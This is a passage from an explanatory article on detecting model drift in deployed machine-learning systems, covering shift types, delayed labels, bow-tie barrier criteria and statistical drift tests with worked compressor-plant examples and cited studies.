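# Preventive barriers against model drift: drift detectors, confidence thresholds, challenge datasets and independent verification

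## What model drift is and what a barrier against it must do

Model drift is a fall in the quality of a deployed model's outputs over time, whatever its cause. Developers fit a machine-learning model to past examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, and usually freeze those weights when the model goes into service. But conditions keep changing. Hospitals admit different patients, banks attract different borrowers, plants replace worn machines, and suppliers update the software that delivers the data. A drifting model still returns outputs in the usual format and at the usual speed, so its users get no error message and may rely on it for months after it has become unreliable.

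Some of the longest records of model drift come from hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of four models for predicting deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. In another study, seven models of acute kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before over nine years, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rate of injury. Tracking only the ranking would have missed this drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

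Four kinds of check are meant to stop degraded outputs before an operator acts on them. The operator is whoever uses the output, such as a control-room technician, a radiologist or a loan officer. A drift detector is a statistical test that compares recent data with reference data from a period when the model worked acceptably, and raises an alarm when they differ. A confidence threshold holds back any output whose confidence score falls below a cut-off. A challenge dataset is a set of cases with known answers that engineers keep out of training and run through the deployed system at intervals. Independent verification is a check of the model by people or systems that do not share its developers, data or weaknesses.

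In an invented example, a plant uses a model to sort 1,000 compressor readings a day into "normal" and "inspect". The managers accept an error rate of 4%, or 40 wrong outputs a day, but not 8%, or 80. To check the model, maintenance staff pick 20 readings a day at random, examine the machines concerned and record the right answer for each. These confirmed answers, which engineers call labels, arrive two weeks after the readings.

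### How a model with unchanged weights gets worse

Write x for an input, y for the right answer to it, and f(x) for the model's output. The error rate is the probability that f(x) and y differ:

error rate = Σ P(x, y) · [f(x) ≠ y]

The sum runs over every possible pair of input and answer, P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair, and the bracket is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes training as a search for the f that makes this error rate small. Freezing the weights fixes only f. P(x, y) depends on the world, and when it changes, the error rate can change too.

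The joint probability of an input x and an answer y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), where P(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) summarizes the usual definitions of drift, in each of which one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays constant.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The objects are the same, but the brightness and contrast are different. Covariate shift does damage when more of the inputs fall where the model is less accurate. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes this in credit scoring,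 where borrowers have moved into a region with little training data. Suppose the compressor model errs on 3% of readings at full load and on 12% at part load, because the plant seldom ran at part load when engineers collected the training data. If a tenth of readings come from part load, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9%. If production falls and six tenths of readings come from part load, it rises to 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.4%, even though the model's weights and the right answer to each reading are unchanged. If the plant instead ran at full load all the time, the error rate would drop to 3%, so that covariate shift would be benign. A shift is harmful if it raises the error beyond a stated limit.

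Label shift is a change in P(y), how often each correct answer occurs, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August on chest X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the same model marks 5% of patients as positive. Since the model is fixed, the X-rays must have changed, and the natural explanation is an outbreak, in which more people have pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true share is even higher, because a model fitted to a rare disease will tend to underestimate it in unclear cases. For the compressors, suppose the model misses 20% of the machines that need inspection and wrongly flags 3% of the healthy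 ones. When 5% of readings come from machines that need inspection, its error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.85%. If a bad batch of bearings raises that share to 30%, the error rate rises to 8.1%.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the right answer for a given input, while P(x) stays the same. In medicine, a new guideline can cause this overnight by assigning a different diagnosis to patients with the same test results. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained before 2023, which may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for. At the plant, engineers might fit seals that tolerate less vibration, so that a reading which used to be harmless now calls for an inspection. The distribution of readings stays the same, and so does the distribution of outputs, because it depends only on P(x)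 and f. The plant therefore can't detect pure concept drift from its records until labels come in.

These definitions overlap, and published versions conflict. Lipton and colleagues point out that during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up, so a label shift changes P(y|x) as well. Dolin and colleagues classify seasonal flu as label shift but also list "changes in outcome prevalence" among the causes of concept drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found some that hold P(y|x) constant and one that requires it to change. They use the term covariate shift only where the inputs cause the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only where the answer causes the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Later writers have mostly dropped that restriction. Moreno-Torres and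 colleagues also set aside cases where both factors change at once, which they considered rare and, in 2012, too hard to solve. But the kidney-injury models were such a case, as Guan and colleagues report that both the frequency of the illness and its relation to the predictors had shifted. The three kinds are therefore best used to ask what could change and which check would detect it. Using them to diagnose a live system requires knowing which factor stayed constant, which is impossible without labels.

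A fourth cause is a fault or change in the equipment or software. A vibration sensor sticks at its last value, a software update switches a pressure channel from bar to pounds per square inch, a data pipeline fills gaps with zeros, or the server loads last year's version of the model. The compressors have not changed, only the data about them or the program that processes the data. Guan and colleagues distinguish slow shifts in the data, which they call soft failures, from single corrupted or missing inputs, which they call hard failures because one of them can produce a confident and badly wrong prediction. The distinction is useful but incomplete, since a sensor can also lose its calibration over months. Services built on language models face a further risk because the provider can alter the model without visibly changing the interface. In one test that Guan and colleagues describe, GPT-4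 changed its answer to 25.5% of the questions in a radiology examination when researchers repeated them several months later, though some of those changes may be due to the model's normal randomness. Faults are treated separately here because retraining, which helps when the world has changed, builds the fault into the model if the new data come from a broken sensor.

### Labels that arrive late

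The label delay is the time between a model's output and the arrival of the correct answer, or label. Banks confirm fraud after a dispute and learn of a default months after granting the loan, and laboratories confirm a diagnosis days after the model's suggestion. Without this delay, drift would be easy to manage, because operators could count errors as they happened and stop the model when there were too many.

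Suppose the error rate at the plant jumps from 4% to 8% on a Monday. For two weeks, the incoming labels still describe readings from before the jump, so managers can't use them to detect it. In those 14 days the model returns about 1,120 wrong outputs, 560 more than the managers accept. The first batch of 20 labeled readings from after the jump then contains an average of 1.6 model errors instead of the usual 0.8, a difference too small to confirm a change from one day's labels.

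A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the same effect on a classifier for mental-health outcomes. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that prove right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector was set to raise an alarm once precision had dropped more than 5% from its starting level. The alarm came several steps after the drift when labels were a week late, and never came when they were a month late. The second result is largely a product of the simulation's length, since a month's delay took up 18 of its 20 steps and left little time for labels to reveal the drift. But operators also have to wait for labels, and for mental-health outcomes the delay may well be a year.

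Delay also makes existing evidence less reliable. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on systems for risk decisions, separates two effects. Confidence in a model declines just from the time since the last confirmed answer, and drift during that unobserved period speeds up the decline. A 4% error rate from two weeks ago is good evidence about today only if little has changed since.

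Which cases get a label matters as much as when. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes estimated error rates that are merely old from those that are biased. The estimate is biased if either the delay or the choice of cases depends on the model's output or on the answer, and waiting does not remove the bias. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The plant avoids this bias by choosing its 20 readings at random. If it examined only the machines its model had marked "inspect", it would learn about every false alarm but none of the missed faults, so a model that had stopped detecting worn bearings might appear to improve.

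### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to show where a safeguard acts. The top event, the moment at which people lose control of a hazard, is in the middle, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers sit between a threat and the top event, and mitigating barriers sit between the top event and a consequence. For a petrol tank, the top event is an overflow. An automatic trip that shuts off the flow when the fuel reaches a very high level is a preventive barrier, and the wall around the tank that catches spilt fuel is a mitigating one. The reference work is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in New York and the Energy Institute in London. The method developed around major industrial accidents, but aviation and healthcare also use it, and the handbook extends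 its logic to financial risks.

The top event for a drifting model is a degraded output reaching the operator. The threats are the three shifts and the equipment faults. The consequences depend on the setting: a compressor that breaks down because nobody inspected it, a tumour that goes untreated, a loan that defaults. All four checks belong on the left. The right side holds whatever safeguards remain once the operator has the bad output, such as a second radiologist's reading or a vibration trip that stops the compressor without any AI.

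The choice of top event determines which safeguards count as preventive. If the top event were "the model's error rate rises", none of the four checks could go on the left side of the diagram, because none of them keeps borrowers or bearings from changing. If it were "the compressor fails", the technician's own scrutiny would count as prevention, and everyone using the diagram would be more likely to rely on it.

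A plant that already has a bow-tie for gas leaks could instead enter drift there as a "degradation factor", something that weakens an existing barrier, and the four checks as "degradation controls". This is more lenient, because in the handbook's glossary, CCPS and Energy Institute allow degradation controls to fall short of the full requirements for a barrier. If degraded outputs have their own bow-tie, each check must meet those requirements.

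### What a safeguard needs to qualify

A barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. These requirements exist because people draw too many barriers. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a conference paper by people who worked on the handbook, Johnson, Manton and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right. They warn that managers may look at such a diagram and conclude that nothing can go wrong. When analysts apply the requirements strictly, one to five barriers usually remain on each threat line.

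A barrier is effective if it can stop the threat on its own. An active barrier, unlike a passive one such as a wall, must therefore detect the condition, decide what to do, and act. An emergency shutdown valve is not a barrier by itself, because it doesn't close without a pressure sensor and a logic controller. By the same rule, *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), counts gas detection, the operator's assessment and the emergency shutdown as one barrier rather than three.

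Most drift monitoring fails because an alarm doesn't lead to a required response. Suppose the plant's drift detector turns a dashboard field red when the readings depart from the reference data. If no rule specifies what happens next and no named person has to respond, the plant has only one of the three parts of a barrier. The barrier is complete when a red field triggers a set response. For example, the software withholds the model's outputs, and technicians return to their fixed inspection rounds until an engineer has found the cause.

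The action also has to come in time, and the four checks differ greatly in how quickly they act. A confidence threshold acts on each output before anyone sees it. A drift detector that works on inputs needs enough readings to tell a change from chance, perhaps hours' or days' worth, and one that works on labels cannot respond in under two weeks at this plant. A weekly run of a challenge dataset can leave a fault in place for six days, though a run before each software update can block a bad update. It is less clear that independent verification is a barrier at all. Johnson and colleagues say that audits and training are not barriers, because they support the barriers without stopping anything themselves. That reasoning rules out a yearly review of the model, but not a verifier who can keep the model, or a new version of it, out of service by refusing approval.

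CCPS and the Energy Institute require independent barriers to have no significant common mode of failure that could degrade two or more of them at once. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) found barriers that looked separate in the diagram but all depended on the same network. At the compressor plant, a single stuck sensor could defeat three checks at once, which is a common-cause failure. If the sensor sticks at a healthy value, the model returns "normal" with high confidence, so the result passes the confidence threshold. A drift detector that examines all the readings together may not notice one faulty channel among many. The challenge dataset consists of stored readings, so the test doesn't use the sensor and gives a perfect result.

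DNV GL and CGE, two firms whose staff wrote much of the handbook, define a barrier as auditable if someone can check whether it works on demand. Confirming that a drift barrier's software is running is not enough, so an engineer might also feed the barrier old readings with the vibration values raised by a fifth and see whether the outputs stop.

### The operator as the last barrier

Joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the United States (CISA) and Australia (ASD's ACSC) lists "AI Model Drift" as a separate risk to plants that use AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom collaborated on the guidance. It attributes drift to incoming data that the training data did not represent and to changes in the production process. The effects it lists include lost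 productivity and reduced safety and availability. It recommends that plants log inputs and outputs, set bounds that reveal drift, and set thresholds for falling back on non-AI systems.

How much harm a drifting model can do depends on its role. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), by three safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, distinguishes three roles that AI can have among a plant's barriers. It can be part of a technical barrier, for example by shutting down equipment automatically. It can monitor the condition of technical barriers and detect anomalies. Or it can help people with safety-critical tasks, such as diagnosing the state of the plant while alarms flood the control room. The compressor model has the third role, and its output affects the machine only through a technician. If the plant wired the model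 to stop compressors automatically, it would become part of a technical barrier, and drift would directly disable that barrier. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about this arrangement in particular, because problems can escalate before operators know of them.

Ringstad and colleagues dispute the idea that a model in a supporting role is safe because a person stands between it and any action. They argue that current approaches to AI risk rely too heavily on the human as the ultimate barrier and assume that oversight is possible and effective. They doubt this because people over-rely on systems that usually work, lose touch with tasks they no longer perform, and lose their skills. Their paper presents a framework without measurements, and they say that practical tools still have to follow. The government guidance largely supports them on this point, though. It recommends keeping humans in the loop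 and holds them responsible for safety, but it also warns of fading manual skills and of false alarms that distract operators.

A technician who has only the model's output does not meet the rules for a barrier, because they can decide and act but cannot detect a wrong output. A wrong "normal" looks the same on the screen as a right one, whether the error rate is 4% (one output in 25) or 8% (about one in 12). CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors or their own senses. A technician with a handheld vibration meter can detect wrong outputs for the machines there is time to visit, but with 1,000 readings a day nobody can visit them all.

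## Checking inputs and outputs for a change in distribution

A drift detector can work without labels. It can compare a batch of recent cases, such as a day's compressor readings or the model's outputs for them, with the reference data that same evening, two weeks before the first labels arrive. To set one up, engineers choose the reference data, the features or outputs to watch, the batch size, the test and the alarm limit. Free software runs all the common tests, so the other choices require most of the skill.

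### Choosing the reference data

The reference period, in which labels have confirmed that the model worked, should be long enough to include the ordinary variation of the process. A reference from a single summer month would produce alarms every winter. Engineers should not use the training data as the reference for outputs, because models tend to be more confident on the cases they learned from than on new ones.

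References also go out of date. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) fitted a simple credit model to loans from 2008 and compared the borrowers of each later year, up to 2018, with those of 2008. The data covered 1.37 million loans from the American platform Lending Club. The population stability index (explained below), the main measure of change in the features, was above 0.5 in every year from 2009 on, against an alarm limit of 0.25. From 2012, all four of the study's monitors were in alarm every year. When Solozobov added random noise to three features to simulate a further covariate shift, the combined alarm score changed in only one of the ten years, because most of the alarms were already on. Solozobov calls the design a stress test, since a lender would normally refit its model much sooner. But any detector with an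 old enough reference will end up permanently in alarm and unable to warn of new changes.

A rolling reference, such as the previous month's data, avoids the permanent alarm, but slow drift can pass unnoticed because each month differs so little from the one before. It is safer to keep the reference fixed and replace it only after checking against new labels that the model still works on recent data.

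### Choosing what to watch

Suppose each compressor reading has 14 features, including vibration, pressure, temperature and load. If the software tests each feature separately, the engineer can see which one triggered an alarm, and a stuck sensor shows up clearly in its own channel. Testing the model's outputs instead requires fewer tests and focuses on changes that affect the model.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these options on two collections of small images, handwritten digits and everyday objects. They created ten kinds of artificial shift, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing part of one class, and tested for a difference in the raw pixels, in several compressed versions of the pixels and in the output probabilities of an image classifier. Tests on the outputs worked best, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 new images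 and 79% with 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for tests on the raw pixels. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the advantage of testing outputs may be smaller for a model with 14 inputs.

Changes in the features can also cancel out in the outputs. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose customers change in two ways, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. An analyst who looks only at the average prediction will wrongly conclude that the customers have not changed. Monitoring both outputs and features is therefore worthwhile, as long as the alarm limit allows for the larger number of tests.

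### Choosing the batch size

Small batches can be checked sooner, but their results vary more by chance. Suppose 20% of the reference readings show high vibration. If nothing has changed, the share in a batch of 50 readings will usually fall between 9% and 31%. In a batch of 1,000, it will usually fall between 17.5% and 22.5%. The plant collects 1,000 readings in a day, but a clinic with 20 patients a day would need ten days to collect even 200 cases.

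A batch should also cover a full cycle of the process. If the compressors run at part load every night, hourly batches will differ from the reference every night and can trigger alarms when nothing has drifted. A daily batch avoids this.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual measure of change in banking. An analyst divides the values of a feature into bins, such as low, medium and high vibration, and compares the share of cases in each bin:

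PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the bins. For each bin, q is its share of the reference data, p is its share of the recent batch, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every bin whose share changes adds a positive amount, so the PSI is zero only if all the shares match.

Suppose that 50% of the plant's reference readings show low vibration, 30% medium and 20% high, and that today's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The calculation is:

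- Low: (0.40 − 0.50) · ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022
- Medium: (0.30 − 0.30) · ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- High: (0.30 − 0.20) · ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

The PSI is the total, about 0.063. A PSI below 0.1 conventionally requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 an investigation, and one above 0.25 a possible rebuild of the model. The plant would therefore do nothing, although the share of high-vibration readings has grown by half. Du Pisanie and colleagues review alternatives to the PSI, including the largest relative change in any bin. Here that change is 0.5, which would draw attention to the high-vibration readings. However, random variation can easily cause false alarms with this measure when a feature has many small bins.

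Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the customary limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, and object that the limits ignore the number of cases. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for the size of chance differences, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With three bins and 1,000 readings, the PSI would exceed 0.006 by chance on only one day in twenty. The plant's value of 0.063 is ten times that and almost certainly reflects a real change. With ten bins and 50 cases, the PSI would exceed about 0.34 equally often, so even a PSI of 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

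Potgieter and colleagues confirmed this with a million simulated datasets for each setting. With ten bins, 50 cases and no change, the PSI passed 0.25 in 23.6% of runs. With 500 cases and a moderate shift, it passed 0.25 in 0.03% of runs. The true index for that shift was 0.1, so a bank waiting for 0.25 would almost never act on it. False alarms and missed shifts are both expensive. Yurdakul (2018) notes in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

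Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method for setting a better limit that takes only a few lines of code. The analyst draws a random batch of the usual size from the reference shares, calculates its PSI, and repeats this many thousands of times. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm limit is the value that only 5% of these batches exceed. The same method works for other measures of change. The PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two datasets. Potgieter and colleagues leave bins that are empty in the recent batch out of the sum, but then a bin that has emptied completely adds nothing to the index, so analysts should check for empty bins separately.

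### Three other tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For each dataset, let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The test finds the value of x at which these shares differ most:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

With n reference cases and m recent ones, D exceeds about 1.36 · √((n + m) / (n · m)) by chance in 5% of tests. For 10,000 reference readings and 1,000 recent ones, that limit is 0.045. In the vibration example, the share of readings at or below the top of the low bin has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40, so D is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm. The customary PSI rule raised no alarm for the same readings because its limit does not depend on the number of readings. The KS test requires values with a natural order, so for a feature such as a customer's loan application channel (branch, online or phone), an analyst would use a chi-square test on the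 counts instead.

The PSI and the KS test cannot detect a change in how features combine when they are applied to one feature at a time. High vibration at full load may be normal, while the same vibration at part load suggests a worn bearing. If high vibration starts to occur at part load instead of full load, the separate distributions of vibration and load can remain unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes because it compares whole readings. A formula called a kernel gives each pair of readings a similarity score, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The test adds the average similarity within the reference data to the average similarity within the recent batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To find out how large a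 result chance alone could produce, the software repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of readings, so large batches are slow to test, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 images. The result also depends on the kernel's width, which determines how close two readings must be to count as similar.

In a classifier test, also called adversarial validation, engineers train a second model to tell recent cases from reference cases. They train it on half of each set and measure its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess, and is right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 test cases, half of them recent, an accuracy above about 52.6% would arise by chance in only 5% of tests. The second model can also rank the recent cases by how unlike the reference they are, so an engineer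 can inspect the most unusual ones first. But it needs enough data to learn from. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, it detected only 21% of shifts with 100 new images, less than half the rate of tests on the outputs. With 10,000 images, it detected 67%.

### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about one of every 20 batches when nothing has changed. If the plant tests 14 independent features every day, the chance of no false alarms that day is 0.95^14, or 0.49. At least one feature will therefore raise a false alarm on about half of all days, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms. The share of days with a false alarm is somewhat lower if some features move together, as pressure and load do.

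The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test runs at 5% / 14 = 0.36% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. If the test statistic is normally distributed and an uncorrected test would detect a shift in one feature on 80% of days, the corrected test would detect it on only about 46% of days. The plant tests again each day, so it will probably still find the shift, but the average wait grows from just over one day to just over two.

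The correction accounts for testing 14 features but not for repeating the tests every day, so a 5% daily chance of a false alarm still adds up to about 18 a year. *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on telling different kinds of drift apart, calls repeated testing at every new block of data invalid under continuous monitoring. To limit false alarms to one a year, the plant would have to run each test at a significance level of about 0.02%. It would then detect the example shift on only 18% of days, so detection would take five to six days on average. No limit avoids this trade-off, so managers have to decide how many false alarms they can accept and how long they can let a real shift continue.

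*KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, recommends fixing the false-alarm rate in advance and setting the alarm limit that produces that rate on stable data from the site itself. In its test, a single limit gave very different results for three groups of patients. The monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts and raised 27 false alarms, but all the false alarms came from one group and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. At a new hospital, a vendor's default limit could therefore raise too many false alarms or miss too many shifts.

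The stable data must also stay in their original order, because shuffling them to average out any drift also removes the resemblance between neighbouring readings. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, detectors with limits set on shuffled data raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs once two real data streams were back in time order. Some of those alarms reflected real drift, and others came from the resemblance between neighbours. Setting the limits on ordered data removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to find the faults that the researchers had planted. Those detectors used labels, but detectors that use only inputs probably face the same problem, because successive compressor readings also resemble each other.

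### Five detectors over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms when they run every day. Singh used about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features such as age and education. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The detectors were the PSI with ten bins and a limit of 0.2, the KS test, MMD, a classifier test, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the gap between two distributions directly. In a second experiment, Singh raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, phased in over ten days, and measured the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm. Singh repeated everything five times with different random draws and averaged the results.

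| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Days with an alarm, ages up 5 years | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

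The PSI result is believable because it agrees with theory. With ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. With 200 cases, the average falls to about 0.045. Singh advises against using the PSI on batches of fewer than about 200 cases, which is reasonable for ten bins and a limit of 0.2. With more bins or a lower limit, the minimum batch size would be higher.

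The results for the other detectors are less reliable. Fourteen separate KS tests at the 5% level should produce about 15 false-alarm days in 30, and even one such test should produce 1.5, yet Singh reports 0.2 to 0.4. The paper concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but its appendix gives identical counts with and without the correction for every test and batch size. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases, which would also help to explain the low KS counts. The paper gives the corrected level as about 0.7%, but 5% divided by 14 is 0.36%. It also claims that the corrected tests are less sensitive but gives no detection rates for them.

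The drift experiment also favours detectors that examine each feature separately, because only age changed. MMD and the classifier test had to detect that change among 13 features that had stayed the same. A shift in how features combine might have reversed the ranking. The table covers only one dataset and one shifted feature, so it can't show which detector is best in general.

### What input tests cannot detect

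Pure concept drift, as with the plant's new seals, leaves both the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged, so these checks cannot detect it, whatever test or limit is used.

Solozobov demonstrated this on the Lending Club data by reversing the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the loans, so that repaid loans counted as defaults and defaults as repaid. None of the monitors' readings changed in any year. This was inevitable because the monitors never used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the software. It is still a useful warning that an absence of alarms doesn't prove a model works. In practice, concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, which may trigger a detector. To detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same, the plant needs labels and a monitor that tracks the error rate.

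### Alarms about harmless changes

Input tests also raise alarms about changes that do no harm. The PSI of 0.063 in the vibration example doesn't measure errors. Suppose the model errs on 2% of low-vibration readings, 3% of medium ones and 10% of high ones. The shift then raises its error rate from 3.9% to 4.7%, past the plant's limit of 4%. If the model instead errs on 3.9% of readings in every bin, the same shift leaves its error rate unchanged.

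Large batches make this problem worse, because with enough data a test will detect any difference, however small. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers, half of them men. If the share of men rises to 50.5%, a KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% and rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although few bankers would rebuild a model because of so small a change.

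Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three live models that forecast sales of individual products at individual locations. The true sales figures arrived a week after each forecast, so the researchers could compare drift with accuracy. Every Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test they ran in March 2022 was highly significant, while forecast accuracy stayed stable. For the smallest dataset, with 332,000 rows in each sample, any value of the KS statistic D above 0.0033 was significant at the 5% level. On 20 March, D for the forecasts reached 0.065, almost 20 times that limit, but the researchers still judged that the distribution had not changed in a way that mattered to the business.

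The researchers hoped to learn whether drift in the inputs gives early warning of a fall in accuracy, but they couldn't tell because accuracy never fell. Two of their three datasets covered little more than a week, and the third less than a month. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a significant test result is not evidence of harm when batches are this large. A longer study might have found that large values of D do come before a fall in accuracy.

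Harmless alarms can occur with smaller batches too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles, then gave it photographs of the same objects from the opposite side. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes lean slightly further to the right in one set. Changes in how an organization records its data can have the same effect. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a credit model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record for marketing purposes, so each customer gains an enquiry without becoming any more likely to default. In this case the alarm is useful, because the model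 will now overestimate the customers' risk.

One remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerance instead of whether there is any change. Potgieter and colleagues propose this for banks, with a "red" result only when the data show that the shares of borrowers in each category have moved by more than the tolerance. But the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the number of borrowers grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories it is about 0.15 percentage points, and in one of their examples a portfolio got a red result although no category had moved by more than 0.72 points. This brings back much of the oversensitivity the method was meant to remove. An analyst who cares about harm would do better to work out how large a shift can be before the error rate becomes unacceptable, and then find the matching alarm limit by simulation.

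Another remedy is to label only the recent cases that a classifier test ranks as most unlike the reference. Rabanser and colleagues check the original model's accuracy on those cases and treat the shift as harmful if accuracy is poor. In their experiments, this required labeling only between one in 100 and one in 1,000 cases. At the plant, technicians could visit the 20 machines with the strangest readings after an alarm. They would still need to make the 20 random visits, because the error rate among strange readings is a poor guide to the overall error rate.

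### Watching where errors do harm

A detector can also concentrate on the cases in which a mistake would matter most. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a model that moderates online comments. A small rise in attacks on a particular group may matter far more than a change in the tone of thousands of harmless comments, yet barely alter the overall statistics. DriftGuard therefore runs several monitors side by side. One compares short sequences of characters across all comments to detect a general change in language. Others track attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, the share of comments it marks as toxic, and the share of all comments that are toxic but that it misses. An alarm from any monitor triggers an update of the model.

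The researchers trained the model on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and tested it on comments from 2017. The general monitor reached 0.0775 on a scale from 0 to 1, below its limit of 0.30, so on its own it would not have warned the moderators. But the share of comments that attacked someone's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.23 points, both above their limits of 0.5 points.

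The second test was less clear. Xin and colleagues took a model they had trained on one collection of toxic comments and applied it to DynaHate, a set of hateful messages that people had written to fool such models. The general monitor reached 0.2796, below the limit of 0.30, and again raised no alarm, while the monitors of uncertainty, toxicity and missed comments all did. But the researchers chose that limit and describe it as an operating point for the experiment. With a limit of 0.25, the general monitor would have raised an alarm too. Running several monitors and acting on any of them also brings back the problem of repeated testing.

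More seriously, the most useful monitors depended on people's judgments. Counting identity attacks required human annotations of the comments, and counting missed toxic comments required the right answers. Both already existed for the old data used in the experiments, but in a live service they would arrive late or not at all. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test them. On Civil Comments, none of the monitors that could have run without human help raised an alarm.

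## Checking whether the error rate has risen

An input test such as the PSI or the KS test raises an alarm when the data change, whether or not the model has become worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should test for harm instead. Managers decide how much extra error they can tolerate, and the alarm goes off only when the evidence shows that the model has exceeded that limit. This method doesn't require anyone to guess which kind of shift has occurred or assume that only one factor has changed.

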